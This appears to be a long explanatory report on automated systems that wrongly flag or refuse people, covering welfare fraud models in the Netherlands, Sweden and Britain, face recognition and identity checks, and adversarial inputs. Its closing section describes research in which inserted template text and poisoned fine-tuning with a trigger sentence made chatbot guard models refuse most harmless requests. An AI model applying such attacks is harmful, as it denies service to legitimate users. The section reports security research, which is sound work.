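The first fraction describes the applicants, and the second describes how the model treats them. The model caught 59% of the faulty applications from non-Dutch people and 44% of those from Dutch people. The formula gives 0.67 × 0.74 for the non-Dutch group, or one wrong flag for every two correct ones, and 1.13 × 0.58 for the Dutch group, or about two wrong flags for every three correct ones. The model treated the non-Dutch group worse, as that group's higher second fraction shows, but the group still had fewer wrong flags per correct one because a larger share of its applications were faulty.

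If the city had equalised the false positive rate by giving both groups the Dutch values of *f* and *c*, the share of flags that were wrong would have dropped to 28% for non-Dutch applicants and stayed at about 40% for Dutch applicants. The gap on that measure would have grown from 6 percentage points to 11. To equalise both measures at once, the city would have had to catch a smaller share of faulty applications in the non-Dutch group, 27% against 44% in the Dutch group.

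A model that made fewer mistakes overall could narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing bias on one measure invariably increases it on another. But when faulty applications are more common in one group than the other, no model that flags some sound applications can simultaneously give both groups the same false positive rate, the same share of faulty applications caught and the same share of flags that are wrong.

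The base rates may be unreliable because they depend on which applications officials judged to be faulty. If officials were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some of the 3,536 flags counted as correct were mistakes, and the model's flags on that group were less reliable than they appear.

Amsterdam chose to compare groups by the share of all applicants in each who were wrongly flagged. The first model wrongly flagged 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of Dutch ones. The city reasoned that the harm comes from groundless investigations, so each group should bear an equal share of them. It rejected another measure, the share of flags that are wrong, because it thought that measure would focus attention too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

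### The pilot in Amsterdam

To correct the bias, the city changed how much weight each past case had in training. It gave more weight to faulty applications from people with a Western nationality and less to faulty applications from people with a non-Western nationality, and did the reverse for sound applications. When the city tested the new model, the two groups had almost the same share of wrong flags. The Pulitzer Center reports that the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers in internal tests.

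As a side effect, the correction substantially widened both the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had similarly warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular part of town.

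In 2023 the city used the model to screen nearly 1,600 real applications but did not let it reject anyone. According to the City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch public register of algorithms, one employee checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, another investigated it and a third made the decision.

The bias came back in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, the same pattern the city had found in its caseworkers' decisions. It also increased the number of investigations instead of reducing them, and these were hardly more likely to find a faulty application.

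Lighthouse Reports plausibly attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was probably too low, because faulty applications were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. Chance may account for part of the reversal, since there were only about 1,600 applications. The city also had no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare with the model's, because the model had replaced them.

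Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project manager had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city's register lists the model as out of use, but as of September 2025 the entry still listed more equal treatment and better selection among the model's advantages.

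Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that this was "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. That is a fair question, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process. But even ignoring the difference between groups, the city had little reason to prefer the model, because in the pilot it flagged more people for investigation without finding faults much more reliably.

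The evidence on Smart Check has its own weaknesses. Data-protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports had to trust those totals, though it saw no sign of tampering. The city also could not reproduce its original split between training and test records. Its new figures for the corrected model differ from its published ones by more than rounding would explain, but they support the same conclusions.

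### Sweden, France and Denmark

Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* uses a random sample with known outcomes, which both Dutch investigations lacked. It examines a model that scores parents who claim compensation for days at home with a sick child. The Social Insurance Agency refused to release data, but its supervisory body handed over records of 6,129 investigations from 2017, including 1,047 randomly selected cases. Women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men, yet the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women, and its flags on them were slightly less reliable. The model was also about 2.5 times as likely to select people with a foreign background, but its flags on them were right 1.2 times as often, which is the same conflict as in Amsterdam. The agency did not dispute these findings but argued that wrongful selection is no disadvantage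 because a human investigator makes the final decision. It was still scoring hundreds of thousands of applicants when the investigation was published, though the 2017 records can't show how its later models behaved.

France's social security agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. In June 2025, the Pulitzer Center reported that campaigners were taking the national welfare authority to court over an algorithm that they say discriminates against people with low incomes and people with disabilities. Amnesty International reported in 2024 that Denmark's benefits agency had been using about 60 fraud models, so a test like the one in Rotterdam would be a much larger job there.

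### Britain's Universal Credit models

DWP has disclosed much less about its Advances model than the Dutch cities did about theirs, and most of the public evidence comes from its own analyses. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an 11-page analysis that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained under freedom-of-information rules. The analysis found statistically significant disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality, but DWP said it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment.

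In July 2025 DWP published a fuller analysis covering April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred requests from different groups to an official, and how often the official then refused the advance. DWP counts a referral as correct if the official refused the advance. Each figure in the table is a ratio. For example, the model was 1.67 times as likely to refer someone aged 16 to 24 as someone aged 35 to 44.

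| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
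| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 for the oldest group is less reliable than the result for people aged 55 to 65, because the oldest group made up only 0.1% of the data and most people their age cannot claim Universal Credit at all. The model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as the comparison group, and officials were much less likely to agree with those referrals. Both fairness measures are therefore unfavourable to the older claimants. DWP accepts that the model does not work as well as it would expect for these age groups.

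How well the model did for non-UK nationals depends on the measure. Officials confirmed referrals of non-UK and UK nationals at almost the same rate, so a referral was about equally reliable for both groups. But the model did badly on Amsterdam's measure, which counts wrong referrals as a share of all requests. If it referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and those referrals were no more likely to be correct, then the share of requests wrongly referred was at least 2.27 times as high for non-UK nationals.

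DWP regards the outcome as good when both ratios are on the same side of 1. This test is weak, because couples passed it even though their referrals were only about a quarter as likely to be correct as those of single people. The model referred couples 0.83 times as often as single people, so both of their ratios were below 1. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.20, which means officials checked couples nearly as often as single people but made only a fifth as many refusals per request.

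The analysis is also limited to age, the only one of the nine characteristics protected by equality law that DWP could test. DWP collects the others through an optional questionnaire, and fewer than 70% of the people whom the model flagged had given usable answers. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes a submission in which Amnesty International warned that DWP may have created systems that nobody can test for discrimination. Better data could reduce the problem, but DWP would still be relying on officials' refusals as its evidence of fraud.

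#### Savings and the case for the model

The model has saved little money directly. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs, Schofield (2025), then the department's permanent secretary, put the saving at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that officials rejected. The National Audit Office (NAO)'s *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* estimates the saving at £4.4 million since May 2022, about a thousandth of the £4.5 billion that DWP's counter-fraud work saved between April 2022 and March 2025. Trendall reports that when a journalist asked whether the model had saved more than it cost, DWP did not say.

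Fraud in advances has fallen by much more than the model's direct savings. In 2020, the audit office reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims over 18 months, worth roughly £100 million to £150 million. DWP's estimate for 2024–25 was between nothing and £60 million. DWP says the model contributed to this fall, and Schofield credits the department's controls as a whole with preventing far more fraud than the model caught directly. Some of that may be deterrence, but nobody has separated the model's effect from that of the other controls. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure exactly how many requests are fraudulent.

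DWP's best argument is that the alternatives are worse. Paying every request without checking would invite fraud, and demanding evidence from every claimant would delay people who need money urgently. Before the model, according to Trendall, all applicants had to attend a meeting in person. A model that directs officials to the riskiest requests spares most people that meeting. By DWP's count, officials checking at random would have had to examine about 2.9 times as many requests to refuse the same number of fraudulent ones.

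The department also says a flag does limited harm because an official decides without seeing the score and a legitimate request typically waits only a day. These safeguards make the Advances model much less dangerous than Rotterdam's, which could bring investigators to someone's home. But they would work just as well if the model referred each group fairly, so they don't justify sending far more older claimants for checks that find less fraud. The NAO notes that the groups the model over-refers are more likely to have to find and provide extra evidence.

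#### Retraining, and a second model

DWP concluded in 2025 that it could reasonably keep the model but would retrain it to reduce disparities by age and nationality. It planned to report the changes in an effectiveness assessment, which it sent to MPs in July 2026 with its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The Public Accounts Committee published it in September.

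In August 2026 the IMA, the watchdog for European citizens' rights, closed its own inquiry into the model. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) concludes that the citizens it protects are at no increased risk of disadvantage. This is hard to reconcile with the ratio of 2.27 for non-UK nationals, unless the IMA does not count a referral as a disadvantage or saw evidence that the retrained model behaves differently. Outsiders can't tell which, because the evidence is classified.

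By November 2026 DWP was testing another model, to select existing Universal Credit claims for its Targeted Case Reviews. IBTimes UK report that these reviews had already saved £1.7 billion, so better selection could be worth far more here than it was for advances. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab worry that the new model will repeat old biases, and say that earlier DWP tools flagged too many older, disabled and non-UK claimants. The 2025 figures support this claim for age and nationality but not for disability, judging by reported illness, because the Advances model was much less likely to refer people who reported an illness. Big Brother Watch say that internal analyses also found disparities in several other pilot tools.

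Dame Sarah Healey, DWP's permanent secretary, says the department will consider alternatives if the new model does not perform as expected. To judge whether the model treats people more fairly than the current process, DWP would first have to measure how its staff's selections affect different groups, as Amsterdam did before its pilot.

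## Face recognition and identity checks that refuse the right person

A fraud model selects which claims an official looks at. Many services check identity before that, and a claimant who fails may never be able to submit a claim. These checks usually compare a face or fingerprint with one on file. Police forces and shops also use face recognition to look for particular people in a crowd, where the harm to an innocent person comes from a false match rather than a failed one.

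### From a photograph to a yes or no

Face-matching systems all work in much the same way, as Grother explains in *Face Recognition* (2026). He works on the face recognition tests at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The software finds and straightens the face in a photograph, and a neural network converts it into a long list of numbers called a template. The software does the same with a second photograph, such as the one in a passport, and compares the two templates to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches the threshold, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person.

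No single number in a template stands for something a person could check, such as the width of a nose. The score is also hard to interpret because, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, it is not a probability that the photographs match, and each developer uses its own scale. A refused user can learn that the score was too low but can rarely find out why.

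A *false non-match* occurs when two pictures of the same person score below the threshold. A *false match* occurs when pictures of two different people reach it. Which error shuts out an innocent person depends on the use:

| Use | Comparison | Error that shuts out an innocent person |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in or claiming a benefit | One-to-one, with the user's own stored picture | False non-match |
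| Boarding a plane by face | One-to-many, with all the passengers on the flight | False non-match |
| Watchlist in a shop or street | One-to-many, with the people the operator wants to find | False match |

In the international standard for these tests, the term "false reject rate" applies only to a whole transaction, which may include several attempts. The error rate for a single comparison can overstate the harm, because someone who fails once and gets in on the second try loses only a few seconds.

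### Ten thousand refusals a month

NIST continually evaluates face recognition algorithms that developers submit. It usually sets the threshold so that false matches are very rare, then counts the false non-matches. On good-quality photographs of visa applicants, the best algorithm failed to match 0.06% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million, according to an older result reported by Neurotechnology, a company that competes in the evaluation. Photographs from border crossings are harder to match. The algorithm ranked 112th on those in March 2026 missed 1.08% of genuine pairs at the same false match rate, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

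A hypothetical service with 2 million logins a month and a false non-match rate of 0.5% would refuse 10,000 genuine logins at the first attempt. At 0.06% it would refuse 1,200, and at 1.08% it would refuse 21,600.

Most services let people try again, but the causes of a failure tend to persist. The user still has the same face or worn fingertips, the same cheap camera and the same ten-year-old passport photograph. Grother lists very poor photographs, long-term ageing, children and injury as the remaining sources of error for good algorithms, and a second attempt fixes few of these. Repeated failures are therefore likely to be more common than if each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of failing, in which case only 50 of the 10,000 would fail twice and probably none would fail three times.

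Suppose instead that one login in a hundred comes from someone who is hard to match and fails 40% of the time, while everyone else fails about 0.1% of the time. The overall rate is still 0.5%, but retries help much less:

| | Refused once | Refused twice | Refused three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts equally likely to fail | 10,000 | 50 | Fewer than 1 |
| Failures concentrated among hard-to-match users | 10,000 | About 3,200 | About 1,280 |

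The refusals also fall on the same people month after month. If the hard-to-match group has 5,000 people who each log in four times a month, nearly a quarter of them will fail three times in a row at least once that month. The service's average error rate would not show this. Allowing unlimited retries is not a good solution, because an impostor would get them too.

Failures can cluster strongly among people whose faces have aged since their stored picture was taken. Grother reports a test of a 2024 Clearview AI search algorithm on 1.6 million border photographs. When the stored picture showed a young teenager and the new one was taken ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men. It did best on people who were between 30 and 60 when first photographed. Searching a large collection is harder than verifying a login, so these figures would overstate refusals at a login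 screen, but an old picture lowers the similarity score in both cases.

### Differences between groups

The two errors have different causes, so they need different remedies. False non-matches depend heavily on the quality of the picture, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera that isn't adjusted for a very tall or short person photographs the face at an angle. An operator can often fix these problems with better equipment.

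False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent. This happens when an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than to pairs from another, which can occur if the training data contained too few people from the first group. Grother reports results for one algorithm with a single threshold, set for an overall false match rate of about one in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, it wrongly matched about one in 24,000 pairs of eastern Europeans, but about one in 1,550 pairs of West Africans. An operator can't simply use a separate threshold for each group, because the identity of the person in the picture is usually unknown.

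In a one-to-one check, this kind of bias mainly weakens security for the affected group, since a stranger can get into their accounts more easily. When faces are compared against a watchlist, it makes people in that group more likely to be stopped for something someone else did.

In an example NIST published from its one-to-many tests, one algorithm produced false alarms for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for eastern European women, and for West African women about 19 times as often. Part of the first difference arose because the searched collection contained about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as eastern European women, which gave the algorithm more chances to make a mistake. But that can't explain most of a 200-fold gap, or any of the second difference, since the collection contained fewer West African women than eastern European women.

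These results are for particular algorithms, and others do much better. But the problem hasn't gone away since NIST first measured it on a large scale in 2019. In September 2026, Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the differences persisted in the latest one-to-one results.

### Why longer watchlists catch more innocent people

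A watchlist search compares each passer-by with everyone on the list, and any one of those comparisons can go wrong. If *m* is the false match rate for one comparison and *n* is the number of people on the list, the chance of a false alarm for an innocent passer-by is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ,

which is close to *n* × *m* when the result is small. NIST (2022) gives a more general version that allows for different groups, and notes that some search algorithms don't follow the formula.

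A false match rate of one in a million would be good for unlocking a phone, but with a watchlist of 18,000 people it would set off a false alarm for about one passer-by in 56. A busy station would have hundreds of false alarms a day, so live systems need a much stricter threshold, which makes them miss more of the people on the watchlist.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested a live facial recognition system made by Corsight and used by Essex Police. With 18,000 people on the watchlist, the system falsely flagged one in 5,700 people who were not on it. With 1,800 on the watchlist, it falsely flagged one in 57,000, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. A list ten times as long produced ten times as many false alarms, as the formula predicts. Both results imply a false match rate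 of about one in 100 million per comparison.

In the laboratory, the system recognised 89% of the people on the list. In Essex, researchers from Cambridge University sent paid actors past the cameras. At the threshold the police used, the system recognised only 50.7% of those on the list. False alarms were extremely rare there too. Crowds, movement and street lighting probably explain much of the gap.

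The two tests' results on bias are more similar than they seem. The Cambridge team found that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants on the list than others, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. NPL's figures show a difference in the same direction, with 94% of Black men recognised and 86% of white men, although Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant differences between groups at the two higher thresholds that NPL examined. A difference that fails a significance test may still be real, and a similar one in a second test makes that more likely. Both findings concern people who are on the list, so they don't show that innocent Black passers-by faced more false alarms.

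Essex Police had earlier planned to set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" to treat groups equally. That number came from NPL's 2023 test of a different company's system, NEC's NeoFace, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. Each developer has its own scale, so a test of NeoFace at 0.6 doesn't show how Corsight performs at 0.6. Even on NeoFace, lowering the threshold to 0.58 or 0.56 made false alarms more common, and they affected significantly more Black people than Asian or white people, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

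### The national police database

British police can also search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database for a face caught on a shop's security camera, for example. They run around 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned NPL to test the Cognitec algorithm behind these searches. When the person was in the test collection, the algorithm found them in more than 99% of searches at the setting police used, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

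That figure covers only searches for people who were in the collection. At a lower setting, NPL also measured how often a search for someone who was not in the collection still returned a match. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. An algorithm with a high hit rate can therefore still wrongly suggest a match about 140 times as often for Black people as for white people.

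Police leaders learned of the bias in 2024 and raised the threshold, which greatly reduced it. Forces complained because the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and the leaders soon reversed the change (Wilding and Boffey, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). Some of the lost matches may have been useful leads, but nobody has published how many. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, was in regular contact with the Home Office but did not learn of the bias until late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

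The Home Office has since bought an algorithm from Idemia. NPL found no differences in its performance between groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*. The Home Office says more cautiously that police can use the algorithm at settings with no significant variation. Police can change the setting, though, and their leaders loosened the Cognitec algorithm's threshold again after forces complained.

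### What went wrong in real lockouts

The matching model is only one part of an identity check, though people often blame "the algorithm" when a check refuses someone. The person also needs a correct record to match against, a working scanner or camera, and somewhere to go if the check fails.

To buy subsidised grain at local shops, households in many Indian states must have a member prove their identity through Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme, often with a fingerprint. India's Economic Survey for 2016–17 quoted authentication failure rates of 49% in Jharkhand and 37% in Rajasthan, compared with 6% in Gujarat and 5% in one district of Andhra Pradesh. Manual labour wears down fingerprints, but differences in scanners, internet connections and local practice are likelier causes of such a wide gap between states. The figures are nearly ten years old and don't describe the system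 today.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar studied the same requirement in a randomised trial covering about 15 million people in Jharkhand (*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*). On average, the requirement alone did not reduce the amount of grain that went missing, but households that had no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card beforehand lost about a tenth of their benefits. A perfect fingerprint matcher would not have prevented this loss, because the fault was in enrolment. When the state later used the electronic records to decide how much grain to send to each shop, far less went missing, but households also received less.

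In the United States, many states used the company ID.me to verify people who claimed unemployment benefits during the pandemic. Applicants took a selfie, which ID.me compared with an identity document, and those who failed could ask for a video call with a member of staff. In the spring of 2021, waits for the call ran to several hours in many states, so claimants with no money coming in stayed locked out while they waited for someone to correct a matching error.

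Sometimes nobody outside the company can tell which part of an identity check failed. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in England, lost access to his account in 2021 after repeated selfie checks, and Uber told him it had found continued mismatches. He brought a discrimination claim with support from Britain's equality regulator and his union, and Uber settled in 2024 without a ruling. Uber maintained that automated face matching was not why he lost access and that its process included human review. If people did review his case, they repeated the error or added to it. The case does not establish that the model was biased, but his experience is what a user would see if the software kept producing false non-matches.

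#### Shoppers on watchlists

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and its system produced thousands of false matches. Staff confronted innocent customers, banned some of them and searched an 11-year-old girl, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Errors were more common in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission barred Rite Aid from using the technology in its shops for five years and criticised it for putting low-quality pictures on its watchlist. Such pictures are dangerous because, as Grother shows, very small, blurred images can produce high similarity scores between strangers.

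Two British shoppers were wrongly treated as thieves for different reasons. In 2024 the BBC reported that Facewatch's face recognition system had wrongly identified a woman as a thief in a Home Bargains shop, where staff searched her bag and told her she was banned from every shop using the system. Facewatch later acknowledged the error. In 2025 the BBC reported that staff had made another woman, Danielle Horan, leave two Home Bargains shops. The system had apparently recognised her correctly, but she was on the watchlist because someone had wrongly accused her of stealing toilet rolls that she had paid for. A more accurate matcher would have helped the first woman but not Horan.

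#### Age checks

Facial age checks became much more common after Britain began enforcing age limits for pornography sites in July 2025 and Australia barred under-16s from holding social media accounts that December. In these checks, a model estimates a person's age from a single picture instead of comparing two pictures.

NIST tests these models too. In May 2026 the best one had a false positive rate of 1.7% in a test known as Challenge 25, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. A false positive here means that the model passes someone who is under age, so the rate doesn't measure how often adults are turned away.

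Challenge 25 turns away many adults by design. The service requires an estimated age of at least 25 so that hardly any 17-year-olds pass, and anyone who appears younger must prove their age another way. A 20-year-old fails even if the model estimates her age perfectly. She is locked out only if she has no suitable document or the service offers no alternative. The service and the regulator decide which documents and alternatives are accepted.

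In January 2026, the online gaming platform Roblox began requiring users to pass a facial age check before they could chat. *Wired* reported that the checks classed some adults as teenagers and some children as adults. These are individual reports, so they can't show how often either mistake happened.

### The case for the checks

Operators have good reasons to check identity. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that fraud in unemployment insurance during the pandemic cost between $100 billion and $135 billion. Some of the fraud involved stolen identities, and a genuine claimant can be locked out when somebody else has already claimed in her name. The estimate covers every kind of unemployment insurance fraud, so it doesn't measure how much fraud face checks prevent.

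Face recognition is also improving quickly. In an example from Grother, two algorithms from 2014 failed to match two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while two from 2024 and 2025 found a strong match. He warns operators against keeping old algorithms, and updating them could probably prevent some lockouts. Fingerprint matching has improved too. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale in latest NIST* reports that Idemia's algorithm missed three in 10,000 genuine matches in a NIST test on 1.6 million records, and that the company says its errors have fallen five to tenfold since 2012. Neither result shows how well a ration shop's scanner will read a labourer's fingertip.

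Live face recognition can run with very few false matches. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces with one false match. But the low error rate did not make the trial useful, since it cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests.

The strongest argument for automated face matching is that people are bad at it. Grother considers algorithms much better than humans at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the human is tired, rushed or untrained. Humans may do better with people they know well, with twins and siblings, and when a small detail such as a scar rules out a match. Replacing the software with a clerk who checks passports would therefore not end wrongful refusals, and could well increase them.

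This also makes it less reassuring that a person checks every match. Some police systems return a fixed number of candidates however low their scores, so when the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate is innocent and the outcome depends entirely on the reviewer. By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after a face recognition error. One woman, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours for a carjacking, even though the suspect in the video was visibly not pregnant.

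In Britain, the Home Office relies on trained staff to catch the national database's mistakes. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that inspectors who examined this in 2026 found that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match. A match does not count as legal evidence of identity, but about a third of the database users in a Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about this.

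## Inputs altered so that a system refuses legitimate users

Worn fingertips, old photographs and carelessly compiled watchlists lock people out by accident, but an attacker can also lock them out deliberately. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a merchant who wants a security system to mistake a competitor's customers for intruders and block them.

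Their taxonomy sorts attacks on trained models by three questions. Does the attacker influence the training data, or only the inputs to a finished model? Is the aim to get something harmful past the model, or to make it refuse legitimate users? And does the attacker care about one particular case or a broad class of them? The answers are independent of each other, so there are eight kinds of attack. The table gives examples for the first two questions:

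| | To get something harmful through | To shut legitimate users out |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker alters training data | Train a spam filter to pass a coming spam campaign | Train a spam filter to block normal email |
| Attacker alters only inputs | Reword spam so that the filter misses it | Fake an intrusion from a legitimate computer so that the system blocks that computer |

Any of these can be targeted or general. The faked intrusions, for instance, could appear to come from one customer's computer or from thousands.

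In 2010 Barreno and colleagues found few attacks that used inputs alone to make a trained model refuse legitimate users. They suspected that an attacker who couldn't touch the training data had easier ways to disrupt a service. The attacker also has to alter what the legitimate user submits, or forge something that the system will attribute to that user, whereas an intruder only has to alter his own input. The risk therefore depends as much on how an attacker could get that access as on how easily altered inputs cause errors.

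### How small changes add up

A linear model, such as logistic regression, adds up weighted inputs to produce a score. For example, a model that screens photographs might block any with a score above zero. Each photograph has 10,000 pixels with a brightness between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. A harmless photograph that scores −4 passes.

An attacker who knows the weights brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Few people would notice a 1% change in brightness. But each change adds 0.001 to the score, so 10,000 changes add 10. The photograph now scores 6, and the model blocks it.

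If the attacker can change each of *n* inputs by at most ε, the score can rise by as much as

ε × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|),

where the *w*s are the weights. This total grows with the number of inputs even though each change stays tiny, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out. With 100 pixels instead of 10,000, the same attack would add only 0.1.

The direction of each change matters too. If the attacker brightened and darkened pixels at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.1 instead of 10. So ordinary camera noise is unlikely to flip the output, and a test on ordinary photographs would not reveal the weakness.

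The same weakness lets an attacker get forbidden images accepted. Reversing every change subtracts 10 from the score, so a forbidden photograph that scored 6 would drop to −4 and pass. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) makes the same kind of reversal with software, adapting tools that disguise malware so that they instead alter harmless programs until a detector flags them.

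Deep neural networks are also vulnerable to small changes, but the linear explanation may not be right for them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were markedly non-linear even close to an ordinary image, and more so in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. Researchers have not agreed on a cause, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023).

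The linear example shows that a readable model can have this weakness. Anyone, including an attacker, could inspect its 10,000 weights. A model with few inputs, such as Amsterdam's Smart Check with 15, leaves much less room for changes too small to notice, though one large false entry could still change its output.

### Learned access control

Access control systems decide which employees may open which files. Many apply written rules to attributes such as a person's department and a file's sensitivity, and researchers have trained models to make these decisions instead.

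The survey *Machine Learning in Access Control* (2022) warns that an attacker could gain unauthorised access by giving an access-control model false information about users and resources, or by hiding some of his own attributes. *Toward secure and practical machine learning-based access control* (Balogun, GhasemiGol and colleagues, 2026) tested black-box attacks on five kinds of deep-learning model and found vulnerabilities across them.

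In the reverse case, lockout, altered attributes make the model refuse someone entitled to access. The arithmetic of the linear example suggests this should be possible too, but neither source shows how often it would succeed. The attacker would also need to change a colleague's record instead of his own, and someone with that much control over staff records could probably remove the colleague's permissions directly.

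### Chatbots that refuse harmless requests

Companies that offer chatbots often use a separate guard model to screen requests. It classifies each request as safe or unsafe, and the service refuses those labeled unsafe. The chatbot itself may also refuse, because its developer trained it to.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tried to cause false positives in both kinds of safeguard. Many chatbot programs add a stored text template to everything the user types. The researchers inserted a short, odd-looking string of words into this template and measured how many harmless requests, including general questions, programming tasks and mathematics problems, were then refused. On Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, about 30 characters were enough to block over 97% of these requests.

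To get this result, the attacker needed a copy of the guard model's fitted values, which Meta publishes, and a way to change the victim's template. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could exploit a flaw in the victim's software or trick the victim into installing a malicious template.

They also tested attackers who could only send requests and read the replies, and attackers who could tamper with a model's fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model. The figures below are the shares of harmless requests refused. For the inserted text, they come from placing it at the end of the request:

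| Model | Inserted text, fitted values known | Inserted text, replies only | Tampered fine-tuning | Tampered fine-tuning plus a trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 85.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-3.5 | Not available | 52.7% | 57.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | Not available | 15.5% | 2.3% | 12.5% |

The fine-tuning attacks used only 10 or 20 bad examples. In the last column, the model learned to refuse requests containing an innocent-looking trigger sentence, so the attacker had to tamper with both the training and the template. The paper's headline claim that fine-tuning made ChatGPT refuse 78% of requests refers to GPT-3.5 with this trigger, and GPT-4o was far more resistant.

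Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted because it reasons before answering. This is doubtful because GPT-4o is not normally classed as a reasoning model and the experiment did not isolate any one difference between the models. Text designed for Llama Guard 3 also worked less well on other models. It made Llama Guard 2, a close relative, block 66% of requests, but made GPT-4o block only 0.7%.

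All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 97% figure is weak evidence about the safeguards of late 2026. But an older guard model isn't necessarily weaker. Llama Guard 3 was easier to exploit than the original Llama Guard, especially when the researchers inserted the text at a random place in the request. In that case, the attack caused the newer model to block 84% of requests and the older one to block 54%.

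#### Newer safeguards

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested part of the same threat by giving several newer guard models harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%, while ShieldGemma flagged none. The prompts were fixed, and nobody searched for the most damaging wording, so a determined attacker might cause more false flags. ShieldGemma's result is hard to judge without its record on real attacks, because a model that rarely flagged anything would also get a perfect score on this test.

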